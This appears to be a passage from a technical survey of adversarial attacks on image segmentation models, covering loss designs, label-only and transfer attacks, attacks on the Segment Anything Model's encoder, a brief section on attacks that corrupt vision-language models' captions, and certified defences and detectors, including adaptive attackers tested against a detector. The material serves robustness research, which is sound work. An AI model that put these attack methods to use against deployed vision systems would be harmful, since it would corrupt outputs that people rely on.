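Croce and colleagues looked for losses that limit the influence of fooled pixels. Their Jensen–Shannon loss measures the distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. With one correct class of probability $p$, its definition simplifies to

$$L_{\text{JS}}=\tfrac12\big[\,2\log 2+p\log p-(1+p)\log(1+p)\,\big]$$

This loss is 0 when $p=1$ and rises to only 0.69 as $p$ approaches 0, whereas cross-entropy rises without limit. The gradient of this loss approaches zero for a pixel that is completely wrong. Croce and colleagues point out that this would be a serious defect in an attack on a classifier, because the attacker would have no gradient to follow when the prediction was confidently wrong. In an untargeted attack on segmentation, the attacker can ignore such pixels because they are already misclassified.

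Their other solution is *masked* cross-entropy, which counts only the pixels that the model still classifies correctly. This brings back DAG's reversion problem, and they acknowledge that pixels may oscillate between right and wrong. Even so, masked cross-entropy was the strongest of the five single attacks by pixel accuracy in 11 of the 18 cases. They ran it with APGD, a version of PGD that adapts its step size, which may have limited the oscillation.

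The table gives the pull of three example pixels under each loss, for a network with two classes. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so only the relative sizes of the numbers within each row matter.

| Loss | Correct, at 0.9 | Correct, at 0.6 | Wrong, at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (PGD) | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| DAG | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| SegPGD, halfway through | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| CosPGD, weights held constant | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
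| Jensen–Shannon | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 |

Every loss except DAG's gives more weight to the undecided pixel at 0.6 than to the confident one at 0.9. This suits an attacker with a small perturbation budget, since undecided pixels are usually easier to flip. Attack-SAM's clipped loss applies a similar idea to SAM, so pixels with scores already far below zero no longer affect the attack.

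A third loss targets mIoU directly. Croce and colleagues compute mIoU by pooling each class's pixels over the whole test set, so an attacker who works on one image at a time cannot optimise it. But the IoU of a class can never exceed the share of its pixels that the model labels correctly:

$$\frac{r_s}{r_s+m_s+f_s}\;\le\;\frac{r_s}{r_s+m_s}$$

The left side is the IoU of class $s$, where $r_s$ counts the pixels of the class that the model labels correctly, $m_s$ those it misses and $f_s$ the pixels of other classes that it wrongly labels $s$. Reducing the right side slightly doesn't guarantee a lower IoU, but driving it close to zero for every class also forces mIoU close to zero. To work toward this, the *balanced* masked loss divides each pixel's loss by the number of pixels its class has in the training data. If birds cover 1,000 pixels and the background 100,000, one bird pixel counts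 as much as 100 background pixels. This loss gave the lowest mIoU of the single attacks in 15 of 18 cases.

Croce and colleagues also changed the search. Attacks sometimes got stuck at the permitted perturbation budget when a larger one would have let them keep making progress. The researchers therefore ran the first 90 of the 300 steps at twice the budget, the next 90 at one and a half times the budget, and the last 120 at the budget itself, moving the perturbation back within the new limit at each change. With the same number of steps, this schedule beat both a constant budget and several restarts in almost every case.

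Their full test, the Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA), runs all three losses and keeps the worst results. On the undefended VOC model at 1/255, it reduced mIoU from 77.2% to 0.6%. SEA used three times as many steps as SegPGD in this comparison, but the balanced loss alone reached 0.8% with 300 steps, so most of the improvement did not come from the extra steps.

### Confidence and boundaries

The attacks above mostly consider only whether a pixel is still correct, but two others also use the network's confidence. In *Uncertainty-weighted Loss Functions for Improved Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, Maag and Fischer (2023) multiply each pixel's loss by $e^{E}$, where $E$ is the entropy of its probabilities, a measure of how undecided the network is. They set the loss to zero only for pixels that are wrong with at least 75% confidence. Pixels that are wrong with less confidence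 stay in the loss because a small change could make them correct again.

The attack in Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, named EroSeg, starts with the least certain pixels and works towards the most certain ones. Uncertain pixels often lie along object boundaries, in complicated textures or on small objects. EroSeg begins with correct pixels whose confidence is below 0.8, and raises the threshold at step $t$ to

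$$\tau_t=1-0.2\,e^{-0.8t}$$

The threshold is 0.91 after one step, 0.96 after two and 0.996 after five, so nearly every correct pixel is soon included. EroSeg also gives object pixels a weight of 0.7 and background pixels a weight of 0.3. The idea is that segmentation networks use a pixel's surroundings to correct its label, and an attack that has already changed the weak pixels leaves the stronger ones with less support. (How far such influence can reach is a matter for the next section.)

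On VOC with a budget of 8/255, EroSeg brought mIoU below 5% in seven steps and below 3% in ten. Ten steps of plain PGD left mIoU at 8.6% on DeepLabV3. Attacking only the fully confident pixels had little effect, which supports starting with uncertain ones. The experiments are weaker evidence that errors spread from pixel to pixel, because cross-entropy already gives a pixel correctly classified with probability 0.999 a gradient of only 0.001 in size on the correct class's logit, and part of EroSeg's gain may come from the extra weight on objects.

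### Attacks that see only the labels

All these methods need gradients. *SegPAR* (Song, Go and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who can only submit images to a model and see the label map it returns. The attack sets each colour channel of a small share of the pixels to 0 or 255, so it limits how many pixels change but not how much each one changes. A reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns from rewards, chooses the pixels and can query the model up to about 1,000 times per picture.

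Imbalance between pixels also affects attacks that don't use gradients. An agent that searches the whole image tends to return to a few large or easily fooled regions. SegPAR instead uses the model's original label map to search each class's region separately.

Pixels that revert to their original label can also distort the reward. An older attack rewarded the agent for every pixel whose label changed from one step to the next, including those that changed back to their original label. SegPAR instead compares each label with the original, giving +1 for a newly wrong pixel, −1 for one that has reverted and 0 for one that switches between two wrong classes. If a step makes 500 pixels wrong and returns 400 to their original class, the older attack counts 900 changes, while SegPAR gives a net reward of 100.

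On 100 Cityscapes images, SegPAR reduced PSPNet's mIoU from 79.3% to 5.7% by changing 3.5% of the pixels. It reduced the mIoU of two transformer-based networks much less, SegFormer's from 80.2% to 34.1% and SETR's from 78.0% to 48.1%. SAM's encoder is also a transformer, but SAM was not tested, and robustness to large changes in a few pixels does not imply robustness to small changes across the whole image. The result shows that hiding a segmentation model's gradients and probabilities is not enough to protect it.

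### What one shared perturbation can do

Better losses cannot remove every conflict between pixels. Let $d_a(\delta)$ be 1 if perturbation $\delta$ makes pixel $a$ wrong and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\sum_a d_a(\delta)\;\le\;\sum_a\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}d_a(\delta)$$

The attacker must use one perturbation for the whole picture on the left side but can choose a different one for each pixel on the right, which can only help the attacker. The two sides are equal only if a single perturbation fools every pixel that any permitted perturbation could fool.

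The two sides can differ. Suppose two output pixels depend on the same colour value, which the budget lets the attacker raise or lower by up to 8 levels. One pixel becomes wrong if the value rises by at least 5, the other if it falls by at least 5. The attacker can fool either pixel alone, so the right side is 2, but no single change fools both, so the left side is 1. Real images give the attacker far more freedom, because each output depends on thousands of colour values, and the attacker may be able to fool one pixel by changing some of them and its neighbour by changing others.

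The gap matters for *robustness certificates*, which are proofs that no perturbation of a given size can change a prediction. The simplest way to certify a segmentation is to certify each pixel separately and count every uncertified pixel as lost. This gives a valid upper bound on the damage, but the bound is the right side of the inequality, so it may be much too pessimistic.

*Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) certifies pixels by running the network on many noisy copies of the image and taking a vote at each pixel. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and one class wins more than a share $\tau$ of the votes, no perturbation of Euclidean length below $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$ can change the result, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The votes are a random sample, so each certificate has a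 small chance of being wrong. With a 0.1% chance per pixel, 100,000 pixels could produce 100 false certificates. The method therefore corrects for the number of tests and abstains where the vote is too close, often along object boundaries.

The guarantee covers all certified pixels at once, because each certificate holds against every perturbation within the radius. It does not account for conflicts among the remaining pixels that could prevent one perturbation from fooling them all. The radius is also small compared with the perturbations allowed in attacks. With $\sigma=0.25$ and $\tau=0.75$ it is 0.17, while a perturbation that changes all 3.1 million values of a 1,024 by 1,024 image by 8/255 has a Euclidean length of about 56.

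*Collective* certificates are designed to use the conflicts. Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues (2021), in *Collective Robustness Certificates*, developed one for graph networks, which label the nodes of a network such as a set of papers linked by citations. Each label depends only on nearby nodes, so an attacker limited to a certain number of changes cannot use the same change to affect two distant labels. The method combines the single-node certificates to calculate how many labels an attacker could flip by distributing the changes optimally. On one citation network, this raised the average number of certifiable changes from 7 to 351. A follow-up, *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022), extends the approach to image segmentation, where a label may depend on the whole picture but usually depends most on nearby pixels.

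That gain relies on a budget for the total change. A limit such as 8/255 applies to each colour value separately, so changing one corner of the image doesn't reduce how much the attacker can change the opposite corner. If two output pixels depended on separate parts of the image, the attacker could attack both as strongly as if each were the only target, and the two sides of the inequality would be equal. Under this kind of budget, conflicts arise only between outputs that depend on some of the same inputs.

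Removing a mask from SAM's output may involve few such conflicts. The mask decoder uses the same vector $w$ for every score in a mask, so shifting the features against $w$ lowers all the scores. Producing a mask of the attacker's choosing is harder, because some scores have to rise while their neighbours fall.

### Why a classifier needs fewer wrong patches

Many image classifiers also compute something like a coarse segmentation before they give their answer. They turn the picture into a grid of feature vectors, average these vectors and apply a linear function to get the class scores. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, uses the fact that averaging and a linear function can change places. If $h_i$ is the feature vector of patch $i$, and $\Theta$ and $b$ are the weights and offsets of the final layer, then

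$$\Theta^\top\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N h_i\Big)+b=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\big(\Theta^\top h_i+b\big)$$

The scores for the whole image are therefore exactly the average of the scores for its $N$ patches. Karjauv ran a 20-step PGD attack towards the class "sombrero" and checked the patch predictions after each step. The attack succeeded by flipping enough patches to "sombrero" to dominate the average, while evidence for the original class remained elsewhere in the image. Karjauv shows this on only one image, so it is unclear how common the pattern is, but the averaging explains why it can happen.

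An image classifier might average scores over a 7 by 7 grid of patches, with the correct class leading the attacker's class by 2 points in each. If the attacker turns that lead into a 3-point deficit in 20 patches, the average lead becomes $(29\times2-20\times3)/49$, or about −0.04, and the label changes. A segmentation model with the same patch scores would still be right on the other 29 patches. To fool it everywhere, the attacker would have to reverse the lead in all 49.

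The same comparison explains why cross-entropy suits attacks on classification better than attacks on segmentation. When a classifier averages its patch scores, pushing an already wrong patch from −3 to −6 helps because it makes up for a patch the attacker could not change. In segmentation, the extra 3 points don't change the label map.

### Whether segmentation is harder to attack

Xie and colleagues call attacks on segmentation "much more difficult" than attacks on classification because there are many more targets, and Croce and colleagues describe a much harder optimisation problem. Akhtar and Mian (2018), in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, report an early argument that the space of adversarial perturbations is "presumably smaller" for segmentation. They add that these perturbations still worked on new images with high probability.

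The claim holds if success means that every pixel is misclassified. The inequality, the patch example and the experiments all support it. Gu and colleagues attacked an undefended PSPNet on VOC with plain PGD and reduced its mIoU from 76.6% to 5.2% in ten steps. Another 90 steps reduced it only to 3.4%.

But those ten steps had already ruined the segmentation. On Cityscapes, they left an mIoU of just 0.96%. An attacker who wants a useless output does not need SegPGD, CosPGD or SEA for an ordinary model at 8/255, and the improvements these attacks report there concern the last few percentage points. Much smaller budgets are enough when the attack is strong. These are SEA's results on the undefended VOC model:

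| Budget | Pixel accuracy | mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 93.4% | 77.2% |
| 0.25/255 | 70.0% | 36.9% |
| 0.5/255 | 31.1% | 8.6% |
| 1/255 | 4.9% | 0.6% |

A perturbation of a quarter of a brightness level leaves most pixels correct but cuts mIoU by more than half. An ordinary image file could not store so small a change, so the first two attacks are tests of the network more than practical threats. An attacker who only needs to lower IoU, rather than change every pixel, can target the pixels that are easiest to change and leave the rest.

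The difficulty matters most to people who test defences. Gu and colleagues trained a PSPNet to resist attacks on Cityscapes. PGD reduced its mIoU to 28.8% after ten steps and to 4.0% after 100. Ten steps are plenty for an undefended model, but a tester who stopped there would have overestimated this network's robustness.

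## Affinity: attacking the relations between image regions

SegPGD, CosPGD and similar attacks use losses that sum one term per pixel. But a mask also groups pixels, since two points on the same dog should both be inside the mask or both outside it. An attacker can target this grouping directly by changing the image so that the encoder produces dissimilar features for parts of the same object.

### What affinity measures

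The *affinity* of two image locations is the similarity between their features. If $h_i$ is the feature vector at location $i$, a common measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$A_{ij}=\frac{h_i\cdot h_j}{\|h_i\|\,\|h_j\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. SAM's image embedding has 4,096 locations, which form about 8.4 million pairs.

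Ke, Hwang and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Affinity Fields for Semantic Segmentation*, trace the idea of affinity to methods older than neural segmentation. These methods treated an image as a graph, with a node for each pixel and each edge weighted by the similarity of the two pixels it joins. They segmented the image by cutting the graph into groups with heavy edges inside them and light edges between them. Ke and colleagues instead use "affinity" for a relation between labels. Their training loss pulls the predictions for two neighbouring pixels together if the correct labels match and pushes them apart if the labels differ.

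Affinities contain less information than the features. An attack can change every feature without changing any affinity by applying the same rotation to all the feature vectors. If every affinity stays the same, the new features must be a rotated or mirrored copy of the old ones, apart from their lengths. An attack can't change affinities without changing features, and for vectors of length 1, if no feature moves by more than $\eta$, no affinity changes by more than $2\eta$.

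Attention weights also link pairs of locations, but they control how much information one location takes from another within a layer. The layer computes them from two separately learned transformations of the features and scales each location's weights to add up to 1. A wheel may therefore take a lot of information from the road while the road takes little from the wheel, whereas affinity is the same in both directions. Attention and affinity are related because locations that exchange a lot of information tend to end up with similar features, but an attacker can target attention separately.

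A *conditional random field* (CRF), a statistical model that also compares pairs of locations, adjusts a segmentation network's labels so that nearby pixels of similar colour tend to agree. The usual version computes similarity from the pixels' positions and colours, not from learned features. An attack with a budget of 8/255 can change the difference between two pixels' values in a colour channel by at most 16/255, so it hardly affects how strongly the CRF pushes their labels to agree. Deep features can change far more under the same budget.

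### Affinity in SAM's mask decoder

SAM's score for a pixel is the dot product of the mask vector $w$ with the pixel's decoder features $z(u)$, which we can also write in terms of the angle $\theta(u)$ between them:

$$s(u)=w\cdot z(u)=\|w\|\,\|z(u)\|\cos\theta(u)$$

Lengths are never negative, so the sign of the score depends only on the angle. A pixel belongs to the mask if its features lie within 90 degrees of $w$. The decoder computes $w$ after the prompt vectors have taken in information from the image embedding, so $w$ can carry information about the clicked object. SAM can therefore be read as selecting the pixels that have a positive affinity with that object.

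This is an interpretation, not how Mintun and colleagues describe the decoder. They call $w$ a linear classifier, and it is not the feature vector of the clicked location or of any other. The affinity between two image locations affects the mask only indirectly:

$$|s(u)-s(v)|=|w\cdot(z(u)-z(v))|\le\|w\|\,\|z(u)-z(v)\|$$

Two locations with nearly identical decoder features get nearly identical scores, whatever the prompt. An attacker who wants to cut one leg out of a dog's mask therefore usually has to make the leg's features differ from those of the rest of the dog. Removing the whole dog is possible without changing the affinities between its features, because the attacker can shift them all together.

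### An example with four patches

Suppose an image has four patches with two features each. The two dog patches have features (1, 0), and the two grass patches have features (0, 1). One attack rotates all four feature vectors by 90 degrees, and another changes the features of one dog patch to (0, 1).

| | Clean | All four rotated | One patch moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dog patch | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
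| Second dog patch | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| First grass patch | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Second grass patch | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Total squared feature change | – | 8 | 2 |
| Affinities changed, out of six | – | 0 | 3 |

An attacker who maximises the feature change would choose the rotation, which scores four times as high. But a method that grouped the patches by affinity would still separate the dog from the grass after the rotation. Moving one patch changes the features much less, yet it breaks the grouping because the second dog patch now matches the grass instead of the first dog patch.

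SAM's decoder has fixed weights and does not group patches this way, so a change common to all the features can also do harm. Suppose the mask vector is $w=(1,-1)$, which gives the dog patches a score of 1 and the grass patches a score of −1. The rotation changes no affinity, but it gives all four patches a score of −1, so the mask is empty. The single move does less damage because the first dog patch still scores 1 and the mask keeps half the dog, for an IoU of 50%.

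The mask would stay the same if $w$ rotated with the features, to (1, 1). SAM computes $w$ partly from the embedding, so $w$ will change. But Meta trained the decoder on ordinary embeddings, and we have no reason to expect $w$ to rotate by exactly the right amount.

The case for attacking affinities therefore depends more on transfer to other networks. Two networks trained separately don't share feature coordinates, so a rotation of one's features has no definite counterpart in the other. But both have probably learned that two wheels of the same bicycle belong together. A perturbation that separates the wheels in one network might also separate them in the other.

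### FSPGD and its transfer results

*FSPGD* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025) builds an attack on semantic segmentation around this idea. Park and colleagues suspected that earlier attacks transfer poorly because they change predictions pixel by pixel and leave the relations between objects intact. In one of their figures, perturbations made on one network with PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD left the features of several bicycle wheels similar to one another in a second network, whose predictions hardly changed. They use the terms "feature similarity" and "spatial relationships" instead of "affinity", but they compute the cosine defined above.

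FSPGD uses features from a middle layer of the encoder. If $h_i$ is the clean feature vector at location $i$ and $h'_i$ the perturbed one, the attack lowers two quantities:

$$L_{\text{ex}}=\frac1N\sum_i\cos(h_i,h'_i),\qquad L_{\text{in}}=\frac1{2K}\sum_{(i,j)\in S}\cos(h'_i,h'_j)$$

$L_{\text{ex}}$ compares each of the $N$ locations with its own clean version. $L_{\text{in}}$ compares the $K$ pairs of locations in the set $S$ within the perturbed image. These are the pairs whose clean features had a cosine above 0.5. In the four-patch example, the rotation lowers $L_{\text{ex}}$ from 1 to 0 and leaves $L_{\text{in}}$ unchanged. Moving one patch lowers $L_{\text{ex}}$ only to 0.75, but it also lowers $L_{\text{in}}$. The attack does not directly reward making the dog resemble the grass, because those pairs are not in $S$. The attack begins with all the weight on $L_{\text{in}}$ and shifts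 it steadily to $L_{\text{ex}}$.

Park and colleagues tested the attack on VOC and Cityscapes with a perturbation budget of 8/255, always transferring to a network with a different encoder. In one VOC test, they made the perturbations on a PSPNet with a 50-layer encoder and applied them to a DeepLabV3 with a 101-layer encoder. PGD reduced the target's mIoU from 82.9% to 59.4%, CosPGD to 64.4% and FSPGD to 16.8%. On the PSPNet itself, CosPGD was the strongest, reducing mIoU to 1.8%, compared with 3.4% for FSPGD. In the corresponding Cityscapes test, PGD reduced the target's mIoU from 67.2% to 22.0%, and FSPGD reduced it to 3.2%.

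PGD and CosPGD are weak baselines here because they were not designed for transfer. Park and colleagues also tested three transfer methods from image classification. The best one on this VOC target randomly resizes the image during the attack, and it reduced mIoU to 35.3%. FSPGD beats it by about 18 points, less than half its margin over PGD.

Whether damage to affinities explains that lead is another matter. Park and colleagues ran each loss separately, and the results for perturbations made on the PSPNet suggest that it mostly does not:

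| Loss | Source: PSPNet, 50 layers | PSPNet, 101 layers | DeepLabV3, 101 layers | FCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 80.2% | 78.4% | 82.9% | 59.8% |
| PGD on the predictions | 7.7% | 54.7% | 59.4% | 45.7% |
| $L_{\text{ex}}$ only | 3.4% | 24.8% | 18.1% | 20.0% |
| $L_{\text{in}}$ only | 4.1% | 61.0% | 61.9% | 37.1% |
| Both, with equal weight | 3.4% | 25.8% | 19.1% | 21.0% |
| Both, with shifting weight | 3.4% | 22.2% | 16.9% | 19.8% |

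Lowering the similarity within the image was enough to ruin the source model, but on two of the three targets, the resulting perturbations did less damage than plain PGD. $L_{\text{ex}}$, which measures only how far each feature has turned, accounts for nearly all of the transfer. Adding $L_{\text{in}}$ with the shifting weight improved the attack by 0.3 to 2.6 points, but adding it with equal weight made the attack slightly worse.

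The choice of layer mattered much more. When Park and colleagues applied the full attack near the end of the encoder, the source model's mIoU fell to 1.9%, but the DeepLabV3 target model still had an mIoU of 72.0%. They present FSPGD as the first attack on intermediate features in semantic segmentation, and most of its advantage seems to come from attacking those features.

The attack's success also depended on which pairs $S$ included. When $S$ included every pair with a positive cosine similarity, the DeepLabV3 target's mIoU rose from 16.8% to 37.5%, making the attack much weaker than with $L_{\text{ex}}$ alone. The within-image term can thus make the attack transfer poorly if it covers unrelated regions, and it helps only a little when the pairs are well chosen.

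Pushing features away from their clean values does not always transfer to another model. *Unsegment Anything by Simulating Deformation* compared two feature attacks on 100 images from SA-1B. The one that only pushed features away barely changed the target model's features, while the one that steered them towards another image's features changed them about as much in the target model as in the source model.

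### Relation attacks on encoders

*Break the Visual Perception* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) compares a feature attack with a relation attack on vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. Their image encoder turns each image patch into a *visual token*, a feature vector that the rest of the model uses to produce text. As with SAM, one corrupted encoding can spoil the responses to many prompts.

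Wang and colleagues' feature attack pushes each token $h'_i$ away from its clean value $h_i$. Their relation attack first groups similar clean tokens into clusters, which often correspond to an object or region. It then pushes each token away from $c_i$, the centre of its clean cluster, to break up the clusters. This is in effect an attack on affinity, although they use the term "relationships" between tokens.

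The two losses are closer than their names suggest. With squared distance as the measure,

$$\|h'_i-c_i\|^2=\|h'_i-h_i\|^2+2\,h'_i\cdot(h_i-c_i)+\text{constant}$$

The relation loss equals the feature loss plus a term that pushes the token directly away from its cluster centre. This term is small if the clusters are tight. In the four-patch example, every patch lies exactly at its cluster's centre, so the term is zero and both losses give 8 for the rotation and 2 for the single move. A relation attack of this kind would therefore also choose the rotation, even though it leaves every relation intact.

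The two attacks also produced similar results. Wang and colleagues attacked 1,000 photographs with a budget of 8/255 and scored how well each model's caption matched the clean picture. LLaVA's score fell from 31.9 to 20.8 with the feature attack and to 20.6 with the relation attack. The relation attack did better on six of eight models, but the two attacks' scores never differed by more than 0.8 points, while both attacks lowered every model's score by more than 9. On captions and questions for another model, Otter, the feature attack succeeded 78.9% of the time, the relation attack 79.2% and the two together 80.9%.

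In *Cross-Point Adversarial Attack Based on Feature Neighborhood Disruption Against Segment Anything Model*, Jiang, Yin and colleagues (2024) attacked SAM itself by disrupting the neighbourhoods of features. The attack is meant to carry over from one click to others. Other attacks on SAM's encoder simply increase the distance between clean and perturbed features.

None of these studies separates damage to affinities from damage to features. No experiment could damage affinities alone, because an affinity cannot change unless a feature does. But an experiment could compare the masks from two perturbations that change SAM's embedding by the same total amount, one of which keeps the affinities nearly constant. Park and colleagues came closest with their separate losses, but they did not match the amount of feature change.

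### Fooling one region from another

An attacker can also exploit the connections between regions with an *indirect local attack*, which perturbs one part of the image to change the predictions in another, non-overlapping part. *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks* (Nakka and Salzmann, 2019) measured how far such an attack can reach.

Nakka and Salzmann worked with 150 Cityscapes street scenes, at a size of 1,024 by 512 pixels. They perturbed only static things such as roads and buildings, and tried to make the network give cars and other moving objects the label of the nearest background. A second term in the loss preserved the labels everywhere else, and more than 98% of those labels stayed the same. PGD ran for up to 100 steps and stopped once it had changed 90% of the target pixels. The experimenters then kept the perturbation at least a certain distance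 from every moving object and measured the share of target pixels that took the background label:

| Network | No minimum distance | 50 pixels | 100 pixels | 150 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 64% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| DRN | 86% | 22% | 3% | 1% |
| DANet | 90% | 81% | 43% | 10% |
| PSPNet | 90% | 73% | 60% | 23% |
| PSANet | 90% | 71% | 65% | 47% |

FCN, DANet, PSPNet and PSANet use the same type of encoder, so the differences probably come from what they add to it. PSPNet averages features over large regions, while DANet and PSANet connect each location to all the others. These additions help a network use context, such as the road beneath a car, but they also let a perturbation on the road affect the features for the car.

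In Nakka and Salzmann's experiments, sensitivity to indirect attacks seems to depend more on a network's use of context than on its accuracy, although they conclude that more accurate networks are more sensitive. DANet and FCN had almost the same mIoU on clean images (67% and 66%), but at a distance of 50 pixels the attack changed 81% of the target pixels in DANet and 2% in FCN.

They also trained a single patch for the centre of every image, using 100 images for training and 400 for testing. A patch that covered 2.3% of the picture changed 60% of all PSANet's predictions, 11% of PSPNet's and 4% of FCN's. It changed colour values by up to 0.30 of the full range, or about 77/255, so in a street it would be a visible sticker.

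Nakka and Salzmann describe these experiments in terms of context and did not measure affinities. The distant perturbation may break the car's resemblance to other cars, or it may overwrite the car's features. SAM's encoder has four layers that mix information across the whole image, so a perturbation could affect distant regions by a similar route. The route alone doesn't determine how strong the effect would be, because PSPNet and PSANet also had such routes and their results differed greatly at 150 pixels.

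### Whether structure protects a model

A model that takes the relations between pixels into account might be harder to fool. A conditional random field (CRF) seems a good candidate because it smooths the labels, and adversarial perturbations usually look like fine-grained noise.

Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017) tested this in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* with CRF-RNN, which adds a CRF to the end of the network FCN8s. Under untargeted attacks on VOC, CRF-RNN was clearly more robust than FCN8s. But making the CRF smooth more strongly did not increase robustness, which instead followed the model's confidence. The highest class probability at each pixel averaged 99.1% for CRF-RNN and 95.2% for FCN8s.

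Pixels that the model already predicts correctly with near-total confidence contribute almost nothing to the gradient, so the gradient gives the attacker little information about how to change those predictions. Researchers call this effect *gradient masking*. The model remains easy to fool, but the attacker's usual method of finding the perturbation works poorly.

Arnab and colleagues confirmed the explanation in two ways. First, they computed single-step perturbations on FCN8s, which has no CRF, and applied them to CRF-RNN. These did more damage than perturbations computed on CRF-RNN itself, although an attacker with full access to a model should normally do better. Second, they ran targeted attacks towards the class to which the model assigned the lowest probability. The loss for that class is high even when the model is confident, so the gradient is strong, and the two models were about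 equally vulnerable to these attacks. The same pattern appeared in DeepLab v2, which applies its CRF as a separate step after the network.

The smoothing terms may not help because an attack can change a whole region at once. If the network labels every pixel of a car as road, the labels are already smooth, so the CRF has no stray pixels to correct.

Structure may be more useful for detecting attacks. Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation*, cut two overlapping crops from an image, segment each separately and compare the labels in the overlap. On a clean image, the labels mostly agree because a car remains recognisable when its surroundings change a little. On an attacked image, they often disagree because the perturbation depends on the context the attacker computed it for. The detector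 averages the agreement over several pairs of crops and flags the image if the average is too low.

Xiao and colleagues tested the detector on Cityscapes with DAG and another attack, Houdini, both used to make the label map show a Hello Kitty figure or a single colour. They report the AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 50%. Against Houdini, the AUC was between 92% and 97% with one pair of crops and 100% with five or more pairs.

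Xiao and colleagues then tested an attacker who knew about the detector and optimised the perturbation for the whole image and for as many random crops as the detector used. The detector's AUC stayed near 100%. Against an attacker who knew about it, the AUC of a simpler detector, which compares predictions before and after blurring the image, fell to 0% in some settings. They attribute the difference to the number of possible crops, which is too large for an attacker to cover.

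But all of those attacks replaced the whole label map. When Nakka and Salzmann ran the same check with 50 random crops, it scored between 0.89 and 1.00 on attacks that perturbed the whole image to fool the model everywhere in it, but between 0.50 and 0.71 on their indirect and patch attacks. The weakest attack on FCN changed 1.7% of the pixels, so most crops contained nothing inconsistent. Their own detector measures how far the features at each location are from the typical features of every class, rather than comparing regions with each other. It scored between 0.87 and 1.00 on the same indirect and patch attacks.

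## Attacking the encoder when the prompt is unknown

An attacker who perturbs a photograph before publishing it cannot know where users will click. Most of the attacks on SAM described so far optimise for one known click, and SAM often still returns a usable mask when the user clicks somewhere else. The attacker can instead optimise for many possible clicks at once, or leave prompts out of the loss and attack the image embedding, which SAM reuses for every prompt.

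### From one click to another

To measure how well an attack transfers between clicks, Zhang and colleagues computed a perturbation for one or more *source* clicks and tested it on a different *target* click in the same image. With one source click, the target click's mask had an average IoU of 0.423 with the clean mask, compared with 0.049 when the attack and the test used the same click. The average IoU for the target click fell to 0.125 with 100 source clicks and 0.097 with 400.

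They attribute this to SAM drawing its mask around the click. A perturbation made for one click therefore mainly removes the mask there and does less damage elsewhere. Adding source clicks across the image forces the perturbation to cover more of it. Going from 100 to 400 clicks helped only a little, probably because most objects already contained a source click at 100.

The rerun of Attack-SAM by Shen and colleagues fits this account. Their test clicks fell inside a rectangle a third as wide and a third as high as the picture, centred on the attacked click, and the mIoU of 4.3% at 8/255 was far below Zhang and colleagues' 42.3% for one source click. Two clicks inside such a rectangle often land on the same object, so an attack on one click has already removed the mask for the other. (The two studies used different images, so the comparison is only suggestive.)

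Perturbations transfer less well when the type of prompt changes. In the example pictures of *Unsegment Anything by Simulating Deformation*, perturbations computed for clicks or boxes had little effect on masks from text prompts, and a perturbation computed for a text prompt had little effect on masks from boxes. The perturbations for clicks and boxes looked like random noise, while the one for text followed the shapes in the image.

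Using more source clicks also has a cost, because the clicks compete for the same perturbation. Zheng and colleagues found this when they tried to make SAM return the masks of a second photograph. They used up to 100 source clicks and tested on 64 others. More source clicks improved the result on the unseen clicks but worsened it on the source clicks themselves. With 100, the IoU with the target mask averaged 57.6% on the source clicks and 47.0% on the unseen ones. (A high value means a strong attack here.)

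Such a conflict can come from the mask vector $w$. Suppose a click on a dog gives $w=(1,-1)$ and a click on the grass gives $w=(-1,1)$. The two scores of any patch then add up to zero, so an attacker who pushes a dog patch out of the dog's mask also pushes it into the grass's mask, whatever change they make to its features. SAM's real mask vectors have 32 numbers and also change with the embedding, which gives the attacker more freedom than in this example, but some of the conflict may remain.

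### Pushing the embedding away from its clean value

Croce and Hein drop the prompt altogether. If $\phi(x)$ is the embedding of image $x$, their attack solves

$$\max_{\delta}\;\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon,\quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^{w\times h\times c}$$

The objective sums the squared changes in all 1,048,576 numbers of the embedding and doesn't use a prompt, mask or decoder. The attacker needs the encoder's weights and computes one perturbed image, which then has to work against every prompt.

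The gradient of this objective is

$$2J^\top\big(\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)\big)$$

where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the embedding with respect to the pixels. At $\delta=0$ the bracket is zero and so is the gradient. An attack of this kind therefore has to start from a small random perturbation, which the gradient steps then amplify.

Croce and Hein attacked the largest of SAM's three encoders with 100 steps of APGD, the adaptive version of PGD. They scored the attack on the 589 mask-prompt pairs from ADE20K mentioned earlier. To make the pairs, they took the largest connected region of every class in each of 100 images, dropped regions smaller than 900 pixels, and clicked on the pixel farthest from each remaining region's edge. These clicks favour SAM because they lie well inside fairly large objects.

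| Budget | mIoU with the annotation |
|---|---|
| No attack | 59.86% |
| 1/255 | 16.71% |
| 2/255 | 11.63% |
| 4/255 | 9.42% |
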